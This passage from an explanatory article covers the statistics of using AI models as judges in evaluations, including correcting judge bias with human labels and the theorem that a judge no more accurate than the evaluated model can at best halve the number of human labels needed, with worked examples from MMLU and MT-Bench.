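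This correction removes the judge's bias from the average but doesn't change individual verdicts, so it can make an evaluation more accurate without improving training rewards.

Another approach estimates how often the judge accepts good replies and how often it accepts bad ones. If the judge accepts 90% of good replies, 30% of bad ones and 72% overall, then 70% of the replies are good, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates and lets them vary across kinds of output.

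### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation between its scores and human labels, $\rho^2$, is at most 0.5. Combining 1,000 human labels with unlimited AI scores therefore gives an estimate no more precise than 2,000 human labels would give alone.

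Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 10 of the 100 answers incorrectly. The judge is 90% accurate, but its usefulness depends on which answers it gets wrong.

| The judge's ten mistakes | $\rho^2$ | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten correct answers | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| Rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones | 0.20 | About 1,250 |
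| Accepts all ten wrong answers | No correlation | 1,000 |

In the best case, the judge finds every wrong answer but also rejects ten correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of questions and the judge makes the same number of mistakes, all of this kind, then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2e}{2(1-e)}$$

This approaches but never reaches 0.5 as $e$ approaches zero. A judge that is right 99% of the time can't do better if the model is also right 99% of the time.

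An uncorrected judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, and model B gets the same 84 right plus 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, a model is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Model A therefore scores 96 and model B scores 90, although B is better.

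The proof assumes that each answer either passes or fails, that the human labels come from a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model is. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for the correction method described above.

In the experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the AI judges' pass-or-fail judgments usually helped less than doubling the number of human labels would have, and often much less. The exception was when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge and human experts' choices were the standard, the benefit approached that of doubling the human labels for some models but never reached it.

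The theorem doesn't strictly cover a contest between two equally good assistants, because each wins half the time and a useful judge is right more often than that. But the variance formula still applies. If a judge errs equally in both directions and agrees with people on 85% of such comparisons, the rate GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench with ties excluded, its correlation with them is 0.7, which is again worth slightly less than a doubling.

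A developer can save more when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or when there is enough data to train a specialized judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four times the human labels. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limits apply to crowd workers when experts set the standard, so replacing an AI judge with people doesn't avoid them if those people are less accurate than the model.
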